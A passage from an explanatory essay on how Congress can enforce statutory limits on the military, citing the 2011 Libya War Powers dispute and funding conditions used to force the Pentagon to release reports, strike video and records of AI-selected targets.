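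Enforcement can be the weakest part of a statute that binds the military. Officers can face a court-martial for breaking binding rules, but a duty placed on the whole department often carries no penalty. Courts frequently refuse to hear cases about military operations, and the victims of a secret programme may never learn that they have a case. The executive can also interpret a word in a statute so narrowly that the limit no longer applies. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya beyond the 60 days allowed by the War Powers Resolution, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities".

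Congress can respond by withholding money, which no supplier can do. The 2026 act held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over overdue reports and unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. The Senate committee's 2027 draft would limit travel money for Michael's position too. Congress could use the same kind of condition to obtain the Minab report or the records of AI-selected targets. That would require enough members willing to confront the Pentagon, but the Pentagon couldn't replace Congress as it can a supplier.
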